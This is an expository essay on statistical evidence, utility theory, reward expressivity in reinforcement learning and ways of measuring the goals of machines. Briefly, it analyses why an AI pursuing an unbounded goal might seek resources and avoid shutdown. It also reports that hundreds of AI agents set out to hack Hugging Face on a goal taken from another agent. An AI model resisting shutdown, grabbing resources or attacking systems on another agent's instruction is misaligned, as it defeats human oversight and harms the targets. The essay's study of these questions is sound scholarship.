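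Frequentists have a good reason to care about the plan. Suppose a researcher tosses a fair coin until the p-value, calculated as if she had fixed the number of tosses in advance, falls below 0.05. By the law of the iterated logarithm, she will succeed with probability 1. A Bayesian who spreads her credence evenly over all possible chances of heads has a similar problem, since at some point the central 95% of her credence will lie entirely on one side of 1/2. A Bayesian who starts with a credence of 1/2 that the coin is exactly fair is safer, because if it is fair, the probability that her credence in this ever falls to 1/21 is at most 1/20.

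### Birnbaum's theorem

According to the likelihood principle, everything that the data show about p is contained in the shape of the likelihood function. The coin's result must then mean the same under both plans, and p-values violate the principle. The American statistician Allan Birnbaum caused a stir in 1962 by deriving it from two principles that many frequentists accept:

- **Sufficiency.** If the probability of some further detail does not depend on p once we have a summary of the data, the detail adds no evidence about p. In 12 planned tosses, for example, the order of the heads and tails adds nothing to their number.
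- **Conditionality.** If a chance process unrelated to p selects which experiment to perform, only the experiment that takes place matters. A laboratory that tosses a coin to choose between a precise instrument and a rough one, and gets the precise one, should report the precision of that instrument and not the average of the two.

To apply his proof to the example, suppose we toss a second, fair coin to choose between the two plans and then get nine heads and three tails. Given this result, the probability that the plan was "12 tosses" is 220/(220 + 55), or 4/5, whatever p is. By sufficiency, learning the plan adds no evidence about p, so the result carries the same evidence under either plan. By conditionality, it also carries the same evidence as if we had never considered the other plan. The result must therefore carry the same evidence about p in an experiment with 12 planned tosses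 as in one that ends at the third tail.

The dispute over this proof has lasted more than sixty years. Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, defends inference that depends on what else could have happened in the experiment. She objects that the proof treats the choice of plan as part of the experiment when applying sufficiency, then ignores that choice when applying conditionality. Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of “On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle”*, replies that her version of conditionality is not Birnbaum's. Birnbaum's principle states only that two results carry the same evidence, not how to calculate that evidence.

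Evans (2014), in another *Discussion* of Mayo's paper, also denied that the proof establishes what people commonly believe it does. The proof connects the two plans by a chain of comparisons, and sufficiency and conditionality each justify only individual links. But if one result carries the same evidence as a second, and the second the same as a third, it is hard to see how the first and third could differ. Someone who rejects the conclusion has better reason to restrict one of the principles than to reject the chain. Gandenberger's *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle* offers a proof that avoids two such restrictions.

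The debate continues, and *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (Lincovil Curivil and Patriota, 2026) uses Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from exact premises, but statisticians must still decide whether those premises express what they mean by evidence.

The theorem has changed practice less than one might expect. According to *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’* (2015), the principle "has few friends", because frequentist methods conflict with it and Bayesians prefer to reason from probabilities rather than from likelihoods alone. Gandenberger himself warns against treating such proofs as arguments against frequentist methods. One can accept that two results carry the same evidence and still want a method with a known error rate. Birnbaum also moved in that direction. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) reports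 that his last paper, in 1977, proposed a concept of evidence based on two error probabilities.

A researcher can use Ville's gambler to control errors without knowing when the tosses will stop. Suppose he divides €1 evenly among betting strategies, one for each chance of heads between 1/2 and 1. After nine heads and three tails he has about €2.73, under either plan. If the coin is fair, the probability that he ever reaches €20 is at most 1/20. So if the researcher rejects fairness only when he has reached €20, she will wrongly reject it at most 5% of the time, whatever her reason for stopping. A Bayesian can also use the 2.73. If she began with a credence of 1/2 that the coin is fair, and spread the rest evenly over the chances above 1/2, her credence that it is fair is now 1/(1 + 2.73), or about 0.27.

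This protection makes the test stricter, since €2.73 is far below €20, while one of the p-values was already below 0.05. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) accepts a violation of the likelihood principle for this reason. Protection against every possible stopping rule makes sense if we do not know the rule, but wastes information if we do.

### What institutions require

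The American Statistical Association warned in a 2016 statement that a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, and that nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. It mentioned Bayesian methods among several alternatives but did not choose between them. In 2019 an editorial in one of the association's journals urged researchers to stop writing "statistically significant". A task force appointed by the association's president answered in 2021 that p-values and significance tests are valuable when used properly.

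Medical regulators have to approve or reject products, so they cannot leave the matter open. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) explained the likelihood principle and acknowledged that p-values depend on outcomes that did not occur. It accepted that a Bayesian and a frequentist could reach different conclusions from the same data, both scientifically valid. But it advised manufacturers to choose one approach before the trial and keep to it, and it still asked Bayesians to report how often their method would lead to the approval of an ineffective device.

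The agency extended its advice to medicines in a draft of January 2026, the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). In a frequentist trial, the probability of wrongly finding any benefit is normally at most 0.025 (the type I error rate). A Bayesian trial typically succeeds if

P(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is a high probability, such as 0.98. The draft describes several ways to choose c. A company can use simulated trials to find the value that keeps the type I error rate at 0.025. The stopping rule then matters again, because extra opportunities to declare success must not raise the error rate. Alternatively, if the prior accurately reflects the earlier evidence, the company and the agency can take the result at face value. A probability of 0.98 that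 the drug works then leaves a 0.02 probability that it does not, and they must decide whether that is small enough. A company can also choose the criterion by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against that of rejecting a good one.

Controlling the type I error rate does not directly limit the share of approved drugs that fail to work. Suppose that 200 of 2,000 drugs in trials work, and that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. With a type I error rate of 0.025, 180 working drugs and 45 useless ones succeed, so a fifth of the successful drugs do not work. The FDA notes that Bayesians use "false positive rate" to mean the share of successful drugs that do not work, rather than the share of useless drugs that succeed.

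Priors have already affected an approval. In 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment to prevent recurrent infection with the bacterium *C. difficile*, after a main trial that formally included data from an earlier one. The FDA expects Bayesian methods to be especially useful for rare diseases and for children, where there are few patients. The central message of Ji's *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) is that companies using these methods must justify their priors and criteria for success, and show in advance how the design would perform.

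The European Medicines Agency is less far along. In its January 2026 paper, it called frequentist methods the traditional standard and acknowledged that its position is unclear on Bayesian methods in confirmatory trials, which provide the main evidence for approval. It plans a draft of its advice for September 2027 and a final version for June 2028.

### How much depends on what probability is

The interpretation of probability matters most when deciding whether a hypothesis can have a probability at all. If probabilities are frequencies, as von Mises held, "the probability that this drug works" usually has no meaning. But even a frequentist will use Bayes's theorem when the prior is a frequency. If 1% of a town's residents have a disease, anyone who knows the test's error rates can calculate what share of the positive results are correct. For a new drug, people often argue about whether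 the earlier patients were similar enough to count, which is a medical question.

Views on stopping rules depend less on how one interprets probability. The British statistician Ronald Fisher rejected Bayesian priors but treated likelihood as a measure of evidence in its own right. Someone who thinks probability is a degree of belief can still want to know how often a method would mislead her. Statisticians disagree here about whether to judge a conclusion by how well the data support it or by how often the method behind it goes wrong. Regulators have a practical reason to look at error rates, because companies design their own trials and profit from approval.

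The European agency's open questions are mostly of this practical kind, and agreement about what probability is would answer few of them. The agency wants to know where the data behind a prior come from, how much weight to give those data relative to the new trial, and which measures of error to accept when companies borrow old data.

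## Utility theory as a calculus of goals, 1944 to 2023

A regulator who weighs the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one needs numbers for the harms as well as the probabilities. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get such numbers from preferences. Their theory is the closest thing we have to an established calculus of goals.

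### Four axioms and a theorem

The preferences are between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the four axioms in roughly this form:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
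- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** Suppose we mix A and B with the same third lottery C in the same proportion. The agent likes the mixture with A at least as much as the mixture with B exactly when it likes A at least as much as B.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

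Independence is the least obvious of these axioms. It requires that if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a toss of the same coin for a banana or chocolate. If the coin gives chocolate, both tosses leave you with the same thing, and if it doesn't, you would rather have the apple.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that ranks lotteries as the agent does. The utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

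u(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

### Measuring a utility

Suppose Maria can spend the evening at a concert, a film, a restaurant or at home, and prefers them in that order. We set the utility of the concert at 1 and of staying at home at 0. If she is indifferent between the film and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the concert and a 0.3 chance of staying at home, the film has a utility of 0.7. If the corresponding chance of the concert for the restaurant is 0.4, the restaurant has a utility of 0.4.

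Suppose she is now offered a coin toss between the film and the restaurant. By independence, we can replace each of these with the lottery she likes equally well. The only possible outcomes are then the concert and home, and the probability of the concert is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. She must therefore prefer the toss to a lottery with a 0.5 chance of the concert. The same replacement works for every lottery, which is the main idea of the proof.

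Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature. If we multiplied all of Maria's utilities by 100 and added 20, they would become 120, 90, 60 and 20, and would still represent the same preferences. So it makes no sense to say that she likes the film 1.75 times as much as the restaurant, since on the new scale the ratio is 1.5. But on both scales the film is exactly halfway between the restaurant and the concert, so she must be indifferent between the film and a coin toss for the concert or the restaurant. Because each person's scale has its own zero and unit, we cannot use the theorem to tell whether Maria wants to go to the concert more than her brother does.

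### Savage's acts

Maria knew the probabilities in these lotteries, but people usually have to decide without knowing them. Ramsey had outlined a way to derive credences and values together, and Savage worked out a full theory in his 1954 book. He started with preferences between acts. An act has a consequence in each possible state of the world. Leaving your umbrella at home, for example, means getting wet if it rains and staying dry if it doesn't.

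Savage obtained credences by comparing bets with the same prize. Suppose you would rather win €100 if it rains than win €100 if your train is late. Then rain is more probable for you than a late train. We can narrow the probability of rain down to a number by comparing rain with events such as series of coin tosses. Utilities then follow much as they did for Maria. Savage proved that if your preferences satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one finitely additive probability function, and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, such that you always prefer the act with the higher expected utility.

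Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequence in some state, changing that shared consequence does not change which act is preferred. Many people violate this principle when they bet on Ellsberg's urn, because they reverse their preference between red and black when both bets also pay on yellow.

Savage also had to assume that a consequence is worth the same to you in every state. Suppose each extra euro is worth as much to you as the last, and you are indifferent between getting €100 if it rains and €200 if it doesn't. Savage would infer that your credence in rain is 2/3. But perhaps your credence is 1/2 and money is worth twice as much to you in the rain, because you need taxis. You would choose the same bets either way, so your choices alone do not determine your credences.

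### What utility measures

Economists use this calculus to study insurance, investment and strategy, but they disagree about what utility is. On the oldest view, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, it is satisfaction or pleasure. Others take it to measure the strength of a preference, which is a state of mind but need not be a feeling. On a third view, inspired by the American economist Paul Samuelson, it is a summary of a person's choices.

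Suppose Maria prefers €40 to a coin toss for €100 or nothing. If €0 has a utility of 0 and €100 a utility of 1, then €40 has a utility of more than 0.5. On the first view, the first €40 gives her more than half of the satisfaction that €100 would. On the second, she may just dislike gambling. On the third, the utility describes only her choice of the €40, and we can infer nothing about her mind from it. All three views allow the same calculations, just as frequentists and Bayesians can both use the addition rule.

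The satisfaction view, unlike the others, could conflict with how people choose. If psychologists could measure satisfaction directly, they might find that a person's choices do not maximise its average. Satisfaction would then not be utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, much as propensities may not be probabilities. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) hold that a utility has no meaning apart from the preferences it represents, so two functions that rank everything alike mean the same thing.

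### Allais's gambles

The parallel with probability is weaker when it comes to the axioms themselves. Few people doubt finite additivity as a rule for credences, but in 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais challenged independence with an example that still divides decision theorists. In a modern version, you draw one of 100 tickets, and the gambles pay as follows:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
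|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1 million | €1 million | €1 million |
| B | nothing | €5 million | €1 million |
| C | €1 million | €1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | €5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D to C, because a 10% chance is nearly as good as an 11% chance and the prize is much larger. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the first 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. By independence, anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. In terms of utilities, the preference for A implies

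0.11 u(€1 million) > 0.10 u(€5 million) + 0.01 u(nothing)

and the preference for D implies the reverse.

Savage admitted that he had first chosen A and D himself. After arranging the gambles by ticket, he decided this was a mistake and changed his second choice. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable, because certainty has a value of its own. One can also defend those choices without giving up independence. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million is arguably worse than just winning nothing, so ticket 1 leads to different outcomes in B and D. This defence is plausible here, but if we allowed it without limit, we could explain away any violation by describing the outcomes more finely.

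Some goals that an organisation might adopt also violate independence. Suppose a courier firm wants as many deliveries as possible, as long as its van uses no more than 10 litres of fuel a day on average. Plan A gives 5 deliveries a day for 10 litres and plan B gives 8 for 12 litres, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose the van has to stay in the garage on half of all days, chosen at random. Plan A then averages 2.5 deliveries and 5 litres a day, while plan B averages 4 deliveries and 6 litres. Both are within the limit, so the firm now prefers B. Bowling and colleagues show that objectives with this kind of constraint can violate continuity as well.

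### Options that nobody can rank

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it allows an agent to be indifferent between two options but not to be unable to compare them. Suppose you cannot decide between a holiday in Rome and one in Kyoto. If you were indifferent, an extra €10 with the Rome trip should make you choose Rome, but for most people it would not. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) makes a similar point about values such as happiness and justice, which completeness requires an agent to rank even though some philosophers think they have no common measure.

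The Israeli-American mathematician Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences, much as a set of probability functions can represent beliefs about Ellsberg's urn. You prefer one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. If Rome has a utility of 0.6 and Kyoto 0.5 in one function, and the reverse in another, you have no preference between them. The extra €10 adds 0.01 to Rome's utility in both functions, but you still have no preference.

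Dropping the continuity axiom allows goals with strict priorities. A driver violates the axiom if she would never accept any additional risk of a crash, however small, to arrive earlier. No single utility function can represent her preferences, but a ranked list of objectives can, with safety first and speed used only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) sets out axioms for agents with such ranked objectives.

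### Would advanced AI have to obey the axioms?

The usual defence of the axioms resembles the Dutch book argument for the probability calculus. Someone who prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot will pay a penny for each exchange and end up with the original apple and three pence less. Some writers on AI have concluded that a sufficiently advanced system would avoid such losses, and so would act as if it maximised expected utility.

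Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines this argument for AI systems at least roughly as capable as people. The argument's first premise is that an agent that violates any of the axioms can be led into a sure loss. Bales points out that nobody has shown this for the continuity axiom. The driver who puts safety strictly first might pay a penny to avoid any risk of a crash, whether it is 10%, 0.01% or smaller. She gets a lower risk in return, so this is not a sure loss, though it may seem foolish.

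The exploitability argument for completeness is disputed. Suppose you have the Rome trip with the extra €10. You might swap it for Kyoto, since you prefer neither, and then swap Kyoto for Rome without the €10, which leaves you worse off than at the start. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. Bales suspects that the argument nevertheless works when the aim is to predict behaviour.

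The second premise is that advanced AI will not be exploitable, because developers and competition will remove such weaknesses. Bales also doubts this. A weakness does no harm unless somebody knows about it and can use it, and a swindler who cannot exploit a cycle of preferences can still lie. Company boards survive in competitive markets even though majority voting can produce cycles. For example, if three board members rank plans X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

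Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that could go into other abilities, such as understanding the stock market, and maximising expected utility exactly over a detailed model of the world requires too much computation. Bales concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation may push AI systems towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they often meet, without making them satisfy the axioms everywhere. This seems right, but it is a much weaker conclusion than the argument's supporters wanted.

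### When every behaviour maximises something

Even if an AI system maximised expected utility, we could not predict its behaviour from that fact alone. The trader who paid three pence to get the same apple back need not have cyclic preferences. He may prefer a banana to an apple at noon, a carrot to a banana at one o'clock and an apple to a carrot at two. If the outcomes include the times, these preferences contain no cycle, and his trades are consistent with maximising expected utility.

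The same method works for anything an agent could do. If outcomes are whole histories, we can give a utility of 1 to the history in which the agent acts as it actually does, and 0 to every other. The agent then maximises expected utility whether it plays chess, twitches or stands still, so the theorem is still true but rules out no behaviour.

Bales replies that the theory regains its content if we restrict the utility function. If the trader's utility can depend only on the fruit and money he has at the end, and he prefers more money to less, his three trades do not maximise it. But this restriction assumes that he does not care about the time of day or variety, which is already a claim about his goals. We must also restrict his credences, because a trader who believed that every exchange brought him luck could still make these trades.

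For AI systems, Bales suggests we might justify such restrictions by studying current training methods, or by arguing that a system's utility function is likely to be simple because simple functions are easier to compute with. For example, if a system gets one unit of utility for every chess game it wins, with no limit on the number of games or when it wins them, we have some reason to expect it to seek resources and avoid being shut down. But this prediction depends heavily on the assumptions that the system values winning at chess and that this goal has no limit. The axioms only let us infer which actions serve that goal.

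Kolmogorov's axioms alone don't rule out any series of throws either. But statisticians have established ways to specify probabilities and test them, whereas no comparable agreement exists on which outcomes and utility functions to allow in describing goals.

### Goals as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI agents, an agent receives a number called a reward after each step and learns to increase the total, which is usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. In 2004, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of such rewards. This reward hypothesis is about whether rewards can express a goal. An agent trained with those rewards may not adopt the goal, and Levine notes that agents often don't.

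Programmers normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that some tasks in some environments cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. In the simplest of their three definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. For a robot on a grid, the task "always move in the same direction" has four acceptable policies, one for each direction, but no Markov reward makes these four better than all the others.

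Another of their examples is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms, and in each room it presses a red or a green button, which does not affect where it goes next. The task is to use a different button in each room. Let v₁(red) be the total discounted reward from always pressing red in room 1, and so on for the other combinations. Then

[v₁(red) + v₂(green)] + [v₁(green) + v₂(red)] = [v₁(red) + v₂(red)] + [v₁(green) + v₂(green)]

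The left side is the combined value of the two acceptable policies, and the right side is the combined value of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both be better than both unacceptable ones. The problem disappears if the robot's state includes the last button it pressed, because we can then reward it for switching buttons.

Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient method for finding a Markov reward that suits a task in a given environment, or showing that none exists. They tried it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. Under nearly all the conditions they tested, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward. A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know where the agent will operate.

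### A fifth axiom

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) connected rewards with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms by adding a condition of memorylessness, under which an agent's past does not affect its preferences about the future. Bowling and colleagues generalised this result in a 2023 conference paper, where they treated a goal as a preference relation on lotteries over finite histories. The four classical axioms alone then imply that some reward function exists, because we can define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings. If the history so far has a utility of 5 and the next step raises it to 7, the reward is 2. But this reward may depend on the entire history, so computing it may require remembering everything that has happened.

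For a Markov reward they needed a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens to a preference between two futures when we put the same step t before both of them. The strength of the preference must change by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, which depends on the step but not on the futures. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have a utility function of the form

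u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and h is the rest of the history.

The robot with two buttons violates the fifth axiom. After it presses red in room 1, green is better than red in room 2, but after it presses green in room 1, red is better. Multiplying the strength of a preference by a nonnegative factor cannot reverse the preference, so no γ fits both cases.

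The axiom also restricts preferences about waiting. Suppose γ is 1 for an hour's wait, and a coin toss decides whether you get good or bad news. Under the axiom, you would have to be indifferent to whether the hour's wait comes before the good news or before the bad. Many people would care, and they could accept the axiom only with a different γ or a more detailed description of what happens.

Bowling and colleagues showed which conditions a goal must meet for Sutton's hypothesis to hold, given their interpretation of its terms, so they neither confirmed nor refuted it. Anyone who rejects independence because of Allais's choices, or completeness because of the example of Rome and Kyoto, has the same reason to doubt that Markov rewards can express every goal. In reply to evidence that people violate the classical axioms, Bowling and colleagues distinguished the goals people can express from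 how people pursue them. This answers the objection that people make mistakes, but it doesn't answer Allais, who thought his choices were correct.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological goals violate independence. It suggests that an animal's needs act as minimum requirements rather than as quantities to maximise. Independence fails if the minimum applies to an average over outcomes, as with the courier's fuel. A minimum for each outcome is not enough, because we can give a utility of 1 to every outcome that meets all the requirements and 0 to the rest. Having several needs is not enough either, because a fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number.

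Abel and Ho compare eleven ways of expressing goals, including Markov rewards, average rewards, ranked objectives, logical formulas about time and short computer programs. They classify eight of the others as able to express more than Markov rewards, though some of these are harder to compute with. They suspect that every account of goals that relates to experience describes some kind of preference relation, but they leave open which axioms that relation should satisfy.

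## Defining and measuring the goals of machines, 2018 to 2026

The formalisms that Abel and Ho compare can express a goal someone already has in mind, but they do not show whether a given machine has a goal, or which one. Most attempts to answer that question start from an idea of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Dennett distinguished between strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about how the thing is built. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever serves those desires. Someone playing against a chess program will predict its moves better by assuming it wants to win than by studying its circuits. For Dennett, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

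Levine thinks AI agents have goals of their own. Levine accepts the common objection that only the person who runs the software has a goal when the software is a calculator, but not when it is an agent. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents set out to hack Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. According to Levine, they got this goal from another AI agent, not from any human.

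### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. To describe a system as a device, we state directly how it responds to each input. To describe it as an agent, we state what it is trying to achieve and work out its responses from that. If both kinds of description start with a probability of 1/2, Bayes's theorem gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

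A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. For the Go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

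Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device model, each move depended on the previous move and on what was in front of the triangle. In the agent model, the triangle headed for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent model as under the device model, so the probability that it was an agent was 0.999. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was below one in a hundred million.

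These results depend on which goals and rules are on the list. In another test the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the device model fitted much better. One could say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but the agent model allowed only the four balloons as goals. The distinction also weakens if any computer program can count as a device, because some programs plan how to reach a goal. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's background knowledge and call their definition of agency relative.

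A rule and a goal can lead to the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects. Levine describes a test of this kind, in which someone connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets colder, the thermostat switches on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder still. A person at the same switch would notice and stop. On this definition the person is an agent and the thermostat is not, although both kept the room warm when the switch controlled a heater. *Discovering Agents* also derives an algorithm for finding agents in data.

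### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

That algorithm only separates agents from everything else, and someone must first label which variables describe mechanisms. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a graded measure. Like Dennett, they ask how well we can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a certain goal, expressed as a utility function U.

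Since real agents make mistakes, we need predictions for agents of every level of skill. For each expected utility that the system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random policy that does exactly that well. This avoids any further assumption about how the agent behaves. For a single decision, such a policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

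e^(β × the action's expected utility)

where β measures skill. If β is 0, the choice is random, and if β is large, the agent nearly always takes the best action. The maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[Σ (ln π′(D) − ln(1/k))]

Here π′ ranges over the maximum-entropy policies for U, and π′(D) is the probability that π′ gives to the system's actual decision D. The sum covers all the system's decisions, E is the average over its actual behaviour, k is the number of available actions, and ln(1/k) is the score of a random guess.

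Take a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, so the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The most random policy that does this well also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, so

MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln(1/2) ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

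A mouse that always gets the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always turns left also scores 0, because it gets the cheese only half the time, and assuming that it wants cheese does not help us predict its turns.

The score measures evidence for a goal. Each move by the mouse that always gets the cheese is twice as probable if the mouse is trying to get the cheese as if it is moving at random. After ten such moves, the evidence favours the goal over random movement by a factor of 1,024.

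Doubling U or adding a constant to it does not change the score, which is appropriate because the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary. The score is 0 for outcomes the system cannot affect. If we don't know the goal, we can calculate the score for many candidate utility functions and take the highest. MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system can affect next week only through tomorrow's state of the world, it scores at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. We can therefore find evidence of a goal before a long plan finishes.

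The best-fitting goal can still be the wrong one. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area on a grid from one square to four and scored how well candidate goals fit the optimal policy for each size. The true goal's score fell as the target grew, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The highest score among all the candidates stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked as if it were trying to reach only those.

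A more serious limitation is that the score depends on which variables we consider. The mouse that always turns left scores 0 for cheese but 0.69 for being on the left. If utility can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some goal, which is the triviality objection to utility theory again. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative. The score can also be misleadingly low if a system's goal involves something nobody thought to measure.

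### What behaviour leaves open

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves are just as easy to predict from U. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than chance. This would distinguish seeking cheese from avoiding it, but it would not distinguish between machines that make exactly the same moves.

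Suppose three robots take the mouse's place, and let R be a function that gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The first robot, a maximizer, calculates R for each move and picks the highest value. The second, a minimizer, calculates −R and picks the lowest. The third calculates nothing and turns towards the smell out of habit. All three get the cheese every time, so any measure based only on their moves must give them the same score.

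The maximizer and the minimizer have the same goal if a goal is a ranking of outcomes, but different goals if a goal is something inside the machine. The internal difference can matter in practice. If an engineer replaces the stored function in both robots with one that gives 1 for fetching water and −1 for failing to, the maximizer will fetch water and the minimizer will avoid fetching it.

We can tell the robot of habit from a robot that plans by watching how they behave. If the only path to the cheese first leads away from the smell, the robot that plans will take it, while the robot of habit will get stuck. But we have to think of this test, and a robot with more elaborate habits might pass it.

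An agent's beliefs make its goals harder to infer from behaviour. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want it and know where it is, or may want to avoid it and think it is on the other side. Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, so even in principle we cannot recover both from behaviour without further assumptions. Savage's theory faced a similar difficulty, because a bet on rain could reflect either a person's credence that it will rain or how much she values money when it does.

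Inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour, relies on assumptions about how the agent acts. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues list conditions under which experiments can in principle identify a goal. The agent must see the whole state of its environment, maximise its utility perfectly and continue to do so in new environments, and the experimenter must be able to design those environments. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

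### Goals given, world model recovered

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead assumed that we know an agent's goals, because we set them, and asked what we can infer from its success about its knowledge of the world.

The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals that it must achieve in order. A goal can also offer alternatives. A maintenance robot, for example, may have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, the agent can see the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

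Let p be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues proved that if n is greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate p̂ of every such probability, with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

To prove this, they give the agent either-or goals and look at which alternative it pursues. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. We tell the robot either to press a green button and then have the door open at most k times in n pushes, or to press a red button and then have it open more than k times. If k is small, a competent robot presses red, and if k is close to n, it presses green. The robot's choice of button, made before it pushes the door, switches at a value of k/n close to the probability that the door opens.

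For a probability of 1/2, a δ of 0.1 and sequences of 101 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.075. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, the maximum error rises to 0.22, but it falls to 0.022 if the agent can do as well with 10,001 sub-goals. So even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model of the world if it can handle long enough goals. Its model can still miss rare events. For a probability of 0.01, a δ of 0.1 and 101 sub-goals, the maximum error is 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so the estimate could be zero.

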